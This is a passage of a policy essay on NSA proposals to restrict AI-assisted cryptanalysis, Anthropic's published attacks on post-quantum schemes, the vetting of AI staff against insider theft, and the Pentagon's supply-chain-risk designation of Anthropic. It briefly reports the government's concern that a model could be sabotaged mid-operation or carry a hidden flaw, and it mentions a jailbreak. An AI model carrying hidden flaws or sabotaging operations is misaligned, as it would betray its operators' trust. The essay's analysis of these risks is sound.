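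VandeHei also gave a more worrying account of the findings than the companies had. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is compatible with their public assurance that there is no immediate threat. But if his account is right, the most important fact for anyone deciding how quickly to replace old systems is how much computing power it would take, and nobody has published that figure.

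### The rules the NSA is considering

According to Reuters' two sources, the NSA has shown the companies proposed rules, one of which would require government clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Researchers would need a clearance to continue work that began inside their own companies, using their own models, even if they never read a government secret. Getting one could take most of a year under the ordinary process for contractors.

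A narrower version might be easier to run. According to Faisal's summary of the New York Times report, the NSA asked the companies to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. A few cleared people at each company could do that work, as in a liaison office. The agency would still have a great deal of influence over what the team studies.

The NSA is also considering limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic are already adding such safeguards to their commercial and internal models. It will be difficult to block attacks on the mathematics without also blocking ordinary security work. The NSA has told organisations to list everywhere they use vulnerable algorithms, and a model that can read old software could save them months. A filter that refused any question about weak encryption would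 slow the transition the government wants.

Under a third proposal, the NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking. This could help defenders if the agency quickly told the maintainers of the affected systems. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, and it might prefer to exploit a weakness rather than have it fixed. Christopher Soghoian, the security expert who compiled the clues about the affected algorithms, told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots", as Wheatley reported. Reuters described no time limit on the first look and no role for NIST, which sets the civilian standards. The proposal would be much easier to defend if NIST received each finding at the same time and the NSA had a fixed period in which to request a delay.

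### Whether the rules would have legal force

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The answers matter because the NSA has no general power to regulate private companies. The government also can't simply declare a company's mathematics secret. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A discovery by a researcher at a private company doesn't obviously qualify, though it might if she made it under a government contract.

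Contracts may therefore be the simplest route, since the companies could agree to the rules as a condition of supplying the government. The Commerce Department could also use export controls, as it did against Anthropic's models in June. Its rules already cover systems designed to defeat encryption. They generally exempt published research, but the companies haven't published these findings. Reuters noted that Commerce, not the NSA, has historically guarded against the spread of American cryptography.

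So far the NSA seems to have got what it wanted by asking. In a podcast released on December 6, OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". He said the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decisions about how to do it and "who sees what when". This was a concession, since OpenAI had objected in June to officials approving its customers. Altman may sincerely think encryption is a special case, but his company would also gain little from a public fight with a large customer.

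But a request that every leading company obeys has much the same effect as a rule, and it leaves a researcher with no decision to challenge in court. VandeHei said the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime", although he thought the agency's work on encryption was sensible.

### The findings Anthropic published

Anthropic handled an earlier discovery very differently. On July 28, 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, it published an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a computing cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according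 to PostQuantum.com.

There was almost no reason to keep the HAWK flaw secret. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so an attacker who read the paper had nothing to attack. Standards competitions exist to find such flaws before anyone relies on a design. If Anthropic had kept quiet, NIST might have approved a weak standard that users would then have had to replace.

On November 30, Anthropic published another set of results, about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards that the government wants everyone to adopt. Anthropic had first shown the work to the government and to outside cryptographers in the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the group found the new method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. *NSA urges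 faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the work had made it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

This case was harder than HAWK because organisations already use both standards. Anthropic still published, and the review gave readers an independent reason to believe there was no immediate danger. This approach is a good model for important discoveries that can't yet hurt anyone.

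If Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October, either the company finished the lattice work before then or the pause didn't cover that work. A pause that covers only attacks on older cryptography would do much less damage to science than one that also stops researchers from testing its replacements.

The undisclosed weaknesses are different because they affect cryptography that people depend on today. The NSA issued its warning two days after the lattice papers, without naming any algorithm. Otto's article linked the warning to Anthropic's papers, while Matishak and Martin wrote that the connection was unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI did not explain until December 5 that the weaknesses behind the warning were unrelated to lattices. For three days, a reader could reasonably have thought that the government was telling everyone to move to standards that AI had just undermined.

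### Earlier attempts to control cryptography research

The US government has tried before to limit what private researchers do with cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that academics who presented cryptography papers to foreigners might be breaking arms export law. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a way to review research before publication. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send papers to the NSA but could refuse any changes it requested. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought the restraint unnecessary. The government had earlier ordered him to keep his own invention secret, though only briefly.

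The voluntary system avoided a fight over free speech, but it couldn't guarantee secrecy. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new encryption methods by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. Xerox agreed, but someone who had a copy passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

In the 1990s the government relied on export controls, which treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he would need a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In May 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled two to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The judges objected that the scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline for a final decision and no adequate review by the courts.

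The appeals court withdrew its ruling for Bernstein so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a court eventually dismissed the case without settling the constitutional question. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but it left open how much regulation national security could justify.

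The objections in Bernstein's case would apply strongly to a first look with no deadline and no appeal, but they would not necessarily defeat a clearance rule. The government could argue that it was regulating access to dangerous research rather than speech, and that a working attack on the world's banks is more dangerous than a student's encryption program. No court has decided a case quite like this. Reuters observed that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

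Secrecy has sometimes lasted when the people who made a discovery agreed to it. In the 1970s, IBM's engineers knew of a powerful method for attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed the US encryption standard of the time to resist it. After talking to the NSA, they kept the method secret. It stayed secret for more than 15 years, until academics published it around 1990, and the standard protected ordinary users from the attack throughout. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the story in 1994. But few people outside governments were studying ciphers in the 1970s, and IBM could fix the standard before anyone used it.

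### Whether secrecy protects anyone in this case

The case for secrecy starts with the risk of theft. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. An attack on the mathematics is easy to steal because its main idea might fit on a few pages. It could also expose messages that a foreign agency recorded years ago, which no later upgrade can protect. A theft becomes more damaging if researchers keep reducing the computing power the attack needs. A short pause is therefore reasonable while the companies improve their security and the government works out who is exposed.

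Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, makes the best argument against a longer period of secrecy. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports telling the government about dangerous discoveries and giving defenders time to respond, but distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing down research. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and Goldwasser doesn't think mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on her business.

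The HAWK finding supports her argument, because an AI model and one researcher took 60 hours to find a flaw that two years of human review had missed. Governments and companies are now rushing to adopt other post-quantum standards, so this seems a bad time to stop using the best tools for checking them.

OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which supports her second point, since a third company could do the same. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." But the two companies are unusually similar, with the strongest models and many researchers trained in the same places, so their results don't prove that a Chinese laboratory is close. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A general lead in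 AI is a poor measure of progress on one mathematical problem, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a pause of many months would be hard to justify.

Goldwasser's distinction also suggests how much to publish. With an ordinary software flaw, researchers often wait about 90 days before publishing so the maker can release a patch. These weaknesses will take years to repair. Even the president's June order on the transition gives agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin. The companies can't expect to keep the weaknesses secret for that long.

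A hospital's security manager needs to know which algorithm to replace first and roughly how long she has, but like most defenders, she doesn't need the method. The drawback of naming the algorithm is that rivals would learn where to look. But the NSA's guidance has already led experts to suspect 256-bit elliptic curves, so foreign code-breakers presumably suspect them too. The government is therefore keeping useful information from the hospital while gaining fairly little protection against rivals.

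The silence has also done harm. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and cause failures. He also says that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. This makes it hard to correct false rumours. The companies could let the outside reviewers who checked the lattice papers also examine the undisclosed findings and publish a judgement of their severity without revealing the method.

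Outsiders also can't tell whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. Soghoian points out that if it did, and kept them secret to exploit them, the world lost years in which it could have moved to safer cryptography at a normal pace. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which is some evidence that the NSA didn't know, but his centre is part of GCHQ, the NSA's closest foreign partner, and neither agency would readily admit to such a secret. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on mathematics.

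The uncleared researchers were in a better position than the NSA to disclose the weaknesses. They had no foreign codes to break, so they had no intelligence reason to leave the weaknesses unfixed, and they reported them before any known rule required it. A clearance might have let the NSA tell them whether the discovery was new, but it would also have given the agency more power to decide whether anyone else heard of it.

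## Whether sensitive work can be limited to vetted staff

The clearance rule the NSA is considering for cryptography research would exclude nearly everyone who isn't a US citizen. If officials applied the same rule to other sensitive work, such as testing unreleased models, the companies could lose far more people. Whether this would make anyone safer depends on how well vetting stops insiders from stealing secrets. The known cases suggest that limiting what employees can access matters at least as much as vetting.

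### How many people a clearance rule would exclude

According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. This is the figure people quote most often, and it comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. CSET listed the top 100 AI authors at US institutions from 2010 to 2021 by number of papers, by citations, and by a measure that combines the two. The three lists contained 217 different people, and CSET looked up where they worked as of September 2022.

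CSET counted anyone who was born abroad, went to high school abroad or took a degree there, so its figure is not the share who would be ineligible for a clearance. It includes an immigrant who became a citizen twenty years ago and someone from Ohio with a master's degree from Oxford, both of whom could hold one. CSET made no claim about anyone's immigration status. Its sample also resembles a university faculty more than an AI company, since about 74% of the researchers worked mainly at universities while publishing. Most were late in their careers or retired, so the immigrants among them had plenty of time to become citizens.

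Better data exist on AI companies' younger recruits. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) followed 1,757 people who earned AI doctorates from top US programmes. Over half had taken their first degree abroad, and almost 30% of the whole group came from lower-income Asian countries, mostly India and China. The immigrants were more likely than the Americans to join a top AI firm. Where people studied is still only a rough guide to their citizenship, but recent graduates have had less time to naturalise. Foreign graduates may wait years for a green card, especially if they were born in India or China, and must then usually wait another five years before applying for citizenship.

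The share of immigrants can be even higher among top researchers. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 researchers it named as joining were immigrants and seven had been born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). However, these recruits are not a representative sample of Meta's staff.

The leading companies don't publish their employees' citizenship, so nobody outside can calculate how many a clearance rule would exclude. If half of a company's researchers came from abroad and half of those had since become citizens, the rule would exclude a quarter of its researchers. The true figure could be well above or below that. Some naturalised citizens would also be denied clearance, because adjudicators look closely at relatives abroad.

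Some of the people excluded might go to work for a competitor in another country. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading researchers who had studied in China and were working at US institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, and 41 of those worked for companies. Only ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, but one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot, which Anthropic has since accused of copying Claude. Sheehan and Zhuang describe conditions that make it harder for Chinese researchers to stay, including visa delays and prosecutions that often collapsed, though they don't claim that American policy drove Yang away. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

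### What export law already requires

Companies already have to keep some foreign employees away from some work. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, which may need a licence. The rule is narrower than a clearance requirement because it doesn't apply to green-card holders or people with refugee status or asylum, who normally can't get a clearance.

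Defence contractors and chip makers have had to follow rules on deemed exports for decades. These rules are harder for AI companies to follow because, unlike a chip maker that knows which of its files are controlled, an AI company may not know what a model will produce until a tester asks. If a foreign tester asks an unreleased model how to make a nerve agent and it explains, the company may have exported the answer to her country.

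The usual way to manage the risk is a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for who can use controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects the plan to cover physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks, and expects senior managers to be committed to it. Just Security's contributors want AI companies to adopt these plans and to log employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers. A record of opened files would be of little use when a model generates the controlled information in response to a question.

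Some employees would still need a licence. The Commerce Department lets people from partner countries see certain technology without one, but it has no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The company has to apply for each person separately, with a résumé, and keep that person off the controlled work while it waits for a decision. The State Department's arms export rules are stricter. The department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so companies would probably have to exclude them from some weapons tests altogether.

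The arms rules also contain a test that doesn't depend on nationality alone. Under section 126.18, a foreign company with permission to receive American defence technology can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, business ties, and other conduct that suggests the employee might pass technology on. An American company can't use this section to avoid a licence for its own staff, but it could screen them with the same questions.

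According to Just Security, The Information reported that government officials had suggested barring foreign employees from the leading models altogether, and that industry opposition kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order. Ten days later, the export order against Anthropic briefly forced the company to lock its own foreign staff, along with its customers, out of two models.

### Vetting according to access

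Just Security's contributors would match the depth of vetting to the harm an employee could do. Three imaginary employees show how this might work.

The first is an Indian engineer who maintains a company's billing software. The company would check his immigration status and look for his name on government lists of restricted people and organisations. Most employees would need no further checks. This screening is cheap and quick, but it finds only people the government already suspects.

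The second is a Chinese researcher who tests unreleased models for hacking ability. The company would ask about her substantive contacts. If she visits her parents in Chengdu every year and calls them on Sundays, she travels regularly to China and has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Read literally, the test would flag almost every Chinese employee who is on good terms with her family. It would improve on a ban only if the company also asked, for example, whether her relatives work for the state and whether anyone has shown an interest in her job. The company could also adjust her work, for example by keeping her off tests that try to get weapons designs from a model.

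The third is an American systems engineer who can copy a model's weights to another machine. With the weights, a thief could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Under a proposal published in Just Security, this engineer would get the most rigorous check, adapted from the government's own clearance guidelines. He would fill in a detailed questionnaire about foreign ties and debts, and the company would keep vetting him for as long as he had access. The proposal is mainly for foreign employees, but the same reasoning applies to citizens, who can also have debts or be open to blackmail.

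The proposal omits threat investigators, who can read users' conversations. A foreign government might value those conversations more than access to an unreleased model, because they can reveal what dissidents, officials and rival spies are working on. Investigators should get at least the second level of vetting, and the few who can search any account probably need the third.

The companies already limit access in other ways. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. These restrictions apply to everyone who doesn't work in the lab, whatever their nationality.

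### The obstacle in employment law

California law complicates deeper vetting, and most of the leading companies are headquartered there. If an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy of the report.

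These protections make sense for someone applying to work in a shop, who might lose the job because an investigator confused her with somebody else. They cause trouble when the report explains why the company suspects an applicant of working for a foreign intelligence service. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-profit that works against economic espionage, told senators that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He said the act can stop companies from doing such checks at all.

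Just Security's contributors suggest two remedies. The government could do the sensitive part of the check and give the company only a recommendation, which would fit NSPM-11's offer of help with "personnel vetting." Or Congress could override the California act, and similar laws elsewhere, for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

Both remedies would make it harder for an innocent person to correct a mistake. When the government refuses someone a clearance, it normally explains why in writing, as far as secrecy allows, and the person can appeal. If a company rejects an applicant on a private recommendation from the FBI, she might get neither an explanation nor an appeal, and might never learn why nobody in the industry will hire her. If the government helps vet company staff, it should offer them the same explanation and appeal it gives clearance applicants.

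Federal law also generally bars employers from refusing to hire refugees, people granted asylum or recent green-card holders because they aren't citizens, unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires citizenship. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people granted asylum because it wrongly believed export rules required it to. The department dropped the case in 2025 under a new administration. A company that started hiring only citizens for cryptography because the NSA had asked it to, without a formal rule or a contract term, could face a similar complaint.

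### What is alleged and what is proved

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The accusation against him has not been proven, but it has done more than any other case to make AI companies worry about their own staff. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on about September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say that cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he was not authorised to enter, and that on October 5 he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff allegedly opened a bag he had left in another room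 and found his wallet, identity card and a similar recorder.

Prosecutors have since made more serious allegations. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), investigators say they found dozens of recordings, including one of a meeting with foreign government representatives, along with AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. Many of the conversations may have included trade secrets. Prosecutors also say the engineer discussed Saudi AI projects on WhatsApp with a member of the royal family, who told him Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did.

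None of this has been tested at trial. The only charge described in the complaint is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, not stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that, according to his lawyer's motion, prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence for either theory. They replied that he was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. He has pleaded not guilty and his trial should begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). A judge released him in November on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors then asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to the Saudi government, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported.

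The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the indictment, Google hired him in 2019 and he started copying files in 2022, shortly before a Chinese start-up offered him a senior job. A check when he was hired would therefore have found little. Google had records of the uploads but examined them only after learning that he had presented himself to investors as the head of a Chinese company.

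An older case at Twitter is closer to the work of threat investigators. In *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, the Justice Department accused Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo of looking up private information about the Saudi government's critics and other users, and passing it to Saudi officials. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia and has not stood trial. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. He was a US citizen, so a rule against employing foreigners in such work would not have excluded him.

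There is less evidence about the false applicants that Anthropic reported in its stock market filing. The company expected more of them and warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. The statement is probably accurate, because a company can be sued for misleading investors, but the passages quoted in the press do not identify the applicants or show whether Anthropic hired any. North Korea is an obvious suspect, because US courts have convicted people who helped its workers get remote jobs under stolen American identities. Stopping that kind of fraud mostly takes a careful identity check and an in-person meeting, which a company can arrange without the government.

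### Whether clearances would prevent such cases

People who pass the US government's vetting can still betray it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he took a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard who also had a Top Secret clearance, shared secret reports about the war in Ukraine with an online chat group. His superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

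The closest parallel to the theft of a model is probably the loss of the CIA's hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a cleared CIA programmer, stole them in 2016, and the agency found out only when WikiLeaks started to publish them the following year. The CIA had vetted its programmers far more thoroughly than any AI company can, but an internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives.

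Clearances may still be useful despite these cases. Roughly four million Americans are eligible for access to classified information, and only a tiny fraction are known to have leaked any. Vetting may also have rejected spies or discouraged them from applying, but nobody can count them. Holding a clearance also reminds people that they could go to prison for leaking secrets, although Ding's conviction shows that employees who steal a private company's secrets can face prison too.

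A clearance rule would probably have kept Alfozan out of classified work, because he is a foreign national. But prosecutors accuse him of bugging a room he was never allowed to enter, and a rule covering only research staff on sensitive projects would not necessarily have kept him out of the building. The security rules for classified meetings might have helped more, since they forbid unapproved electronics in the room and require regular searches for bugs. Researchers drew a similar lesson from the case and called for tighter controls on what employees can access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

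The value of vetting depends partly on what a company is protecting. The weights of a leading model are very large files, so a company can limit how fast data leaves its network, require two people to approve any copy, and investigate unusual transfers. Those measures work against a dishonest citizen as well as a foreign spy. They do much less to protect a method of breaking encryption, which a researcher could memorise. In that case, the company can only keep the group who know the method small and choose its members carefully.

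The NSA therefore has a better argument for vetting cryptography researchers than it would for vetting testers or engineers in general. Its argument for requiring clearances is weaker, because clearances exclude foreign citizens to protect government secrets that these researchers don't need. The government could investigate the researchers as thoroughly as it investigates clearance applicants, and judge each person by their ties and conduct instead of automatically rejecting foreigners.

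## What companies and staff risk when they disagree

A government that vets researchers or shares secrets with them can also withdraw its trust. A company's investigators might conclude that a US ally ran a propaganda campaign, or its testers might find that a model isn't safe for a job the Pentagon has in mind. They are more likely to say so if the company won't lose its contracts and they won't lose their careers. Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the penalties can be severe, and that an individual employee has much less protection than a large company.

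### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk

Until early 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin.

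That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier.

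On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the company is both a danger and essential. Amodei publicly refused. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

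The government's written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael argued that the military can't see inside a model and so has to trust its maker, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, and that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

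Anthropic replied that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before using it. In court the government no longer disputed the first point. It argued instead that a future model might contain a hidden flaw, but conceded that this was equally true of other companies' models, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

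### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling in 2026 | Suspended the ban on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
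| Main ruling in 2026 | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her best evidence may be Michael's email to Anthropic the day after the designation, in which he wrote that they were "very close" to a deal. He seems unlikely to have wanted a contract with a company he thought might sabotage the military. Lin also held that section 3252 lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems but not order a boycott by every defence contractor. She left the department free to end its own contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

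The appeals court gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm, because what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". The passage is quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

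On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of the purchases that the second law covers, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban.

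Lin's finding of retaliation seems persuasive. The appeals court has a reasonable point about the wording of the second law, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". But its reading could cover almost any AI company that sells to the Pentagon, because they all have usage policies. An unwelcome threat report wouldn't by itself make a company a supply chain risk, but an official annoyed by one could look for a restriction in the company's terms and act on that instead.

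The ban began to hurt Anthropic before Lin suspended it. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A company considering refusing the government also has to expect that a competitor will accept, as OpenAI did when it announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

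Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. They were willing to say so in court, so the actions had not silenced everyone. Anthropic also kept its two restrictions, and officials soon asked for access to its Mythos model, though few companies have a product that the government wants so badly.

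The civil liberties group EFF says the June export order against Anthropic's models may have been further punishment, though it accepts that it may simply have been a misguided security measure. The evidence of punishment is weaker for the order than for the designation, because Amazon had reported a specific jailbreak to officials.

### Krebs and SentinelOne

The Trump administration penalised the security firm SentinelOne over one employee's earlier job. Chris Krebs ran CISA until November 2020, when President Trump dismissed him for defending the security of that year's election. He later joined SentinelOne as chief intelligence and public policy officer. On April 9, 2025, Trump signed a memorandum that revoked any clearance Krebs held and suspended, pending a review, clearances held by people at organisations associated with him, including SentinelOne.

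Trump accused Krebs of using CISA to censor conservative views about the election and Covid-19, and of falsely denying that the election was "rigged and stolen". He told officials to look for any leak of classified information by Krebs, but did not allege one. The only reason he gave for suspending the SentinelOne employees' clearances was their connection with Krebs.

The direct effect on SentinelOne was small. Fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, and the company said it didn't expect any material harm to its business, though its shares fell by about 7% the next day. Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum so that he could fight the accusations without involving the company. SentinelOne's researchers kept publishing threat reports, including one in June 2025 about Chinese hackers who had targeted the company.

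The effect on other firms may have been greater. Reuters asked 33 large American cybersecurity companies about the memorandum, and almost none would comment. Eichensehr and others value these firms' independence from government. Their silence suggests that they saw a risk in disagreeing with the president even about someone else's clearance, though it doesn't show that they changed any findings about hackers.

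SentinelOne could keep working because its investigators mostly used the firm's own data and didn't need classified information, so other companies might decide to rely on their own data too. They might also decide not to hire anyone the president dislikes, which they could do without ever publishing a dishonest report.

### What an appeal can achieve

A contractor's employee has a fairly good right to appeal a clearance decision if the government follows its normal procedure. The right dates from 1959, when the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, an engineer who had lost his clearance and his job over accusations from people he couldn't question. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that still covers contractors' employees.

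Under this procedure, the government sends the employee a written statement of its reasons, and she can reply and ask for a hearing before a Defense Department administrative judge. At the hearing, she can bring a lawyer at her own expense, present evidence and usually question witnesses against her. If she loses, she can appeal to a board. But the government can suspend her access before any of this happens, and she may be unable to do her job while she waits. If her employer takes her off the classified contract, her access ends without any finding she could appeal.

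Courts offer little further help because of the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him the clearance his job required because of his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them and his past drinking problems, and then dismissed him for lacking it. The court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether its judgement about Egan was right. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outsiders are poorly placed to review a prediction about who might betray a secret.

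*Egan* did not settle what happens when officials remove a clearance for an unconstitutional reason, such as punishing speech. In another 1988 case, the Supreme Court let a former CIA employee bring constitutional claims over his dismissal because Congress had not clearly barred them. Lower courts have been cautious about applying that ruling to clearances, and in 2024 the appeals court in Washington rejected an FBI employee's constitutional claims over his clearance. In December 2025, however, a trial judge temporarily blocked the president's revocation of a clearance held by Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. The judge thought he could intervene because nobody had assessed Zaid individually.

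The same argument might help a company employee who loses her clearance along with all her colleagues. It would help much less if an official wrote a short individual assessment citing a plausible reason, such as her relatives abroad. She would then have to prove that the real reason was her opinion, and the evidence might be classified.

### The OpenAI dismissals

An employer can silence someone more easily than the government can. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". The Wall Street Journal had reported that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

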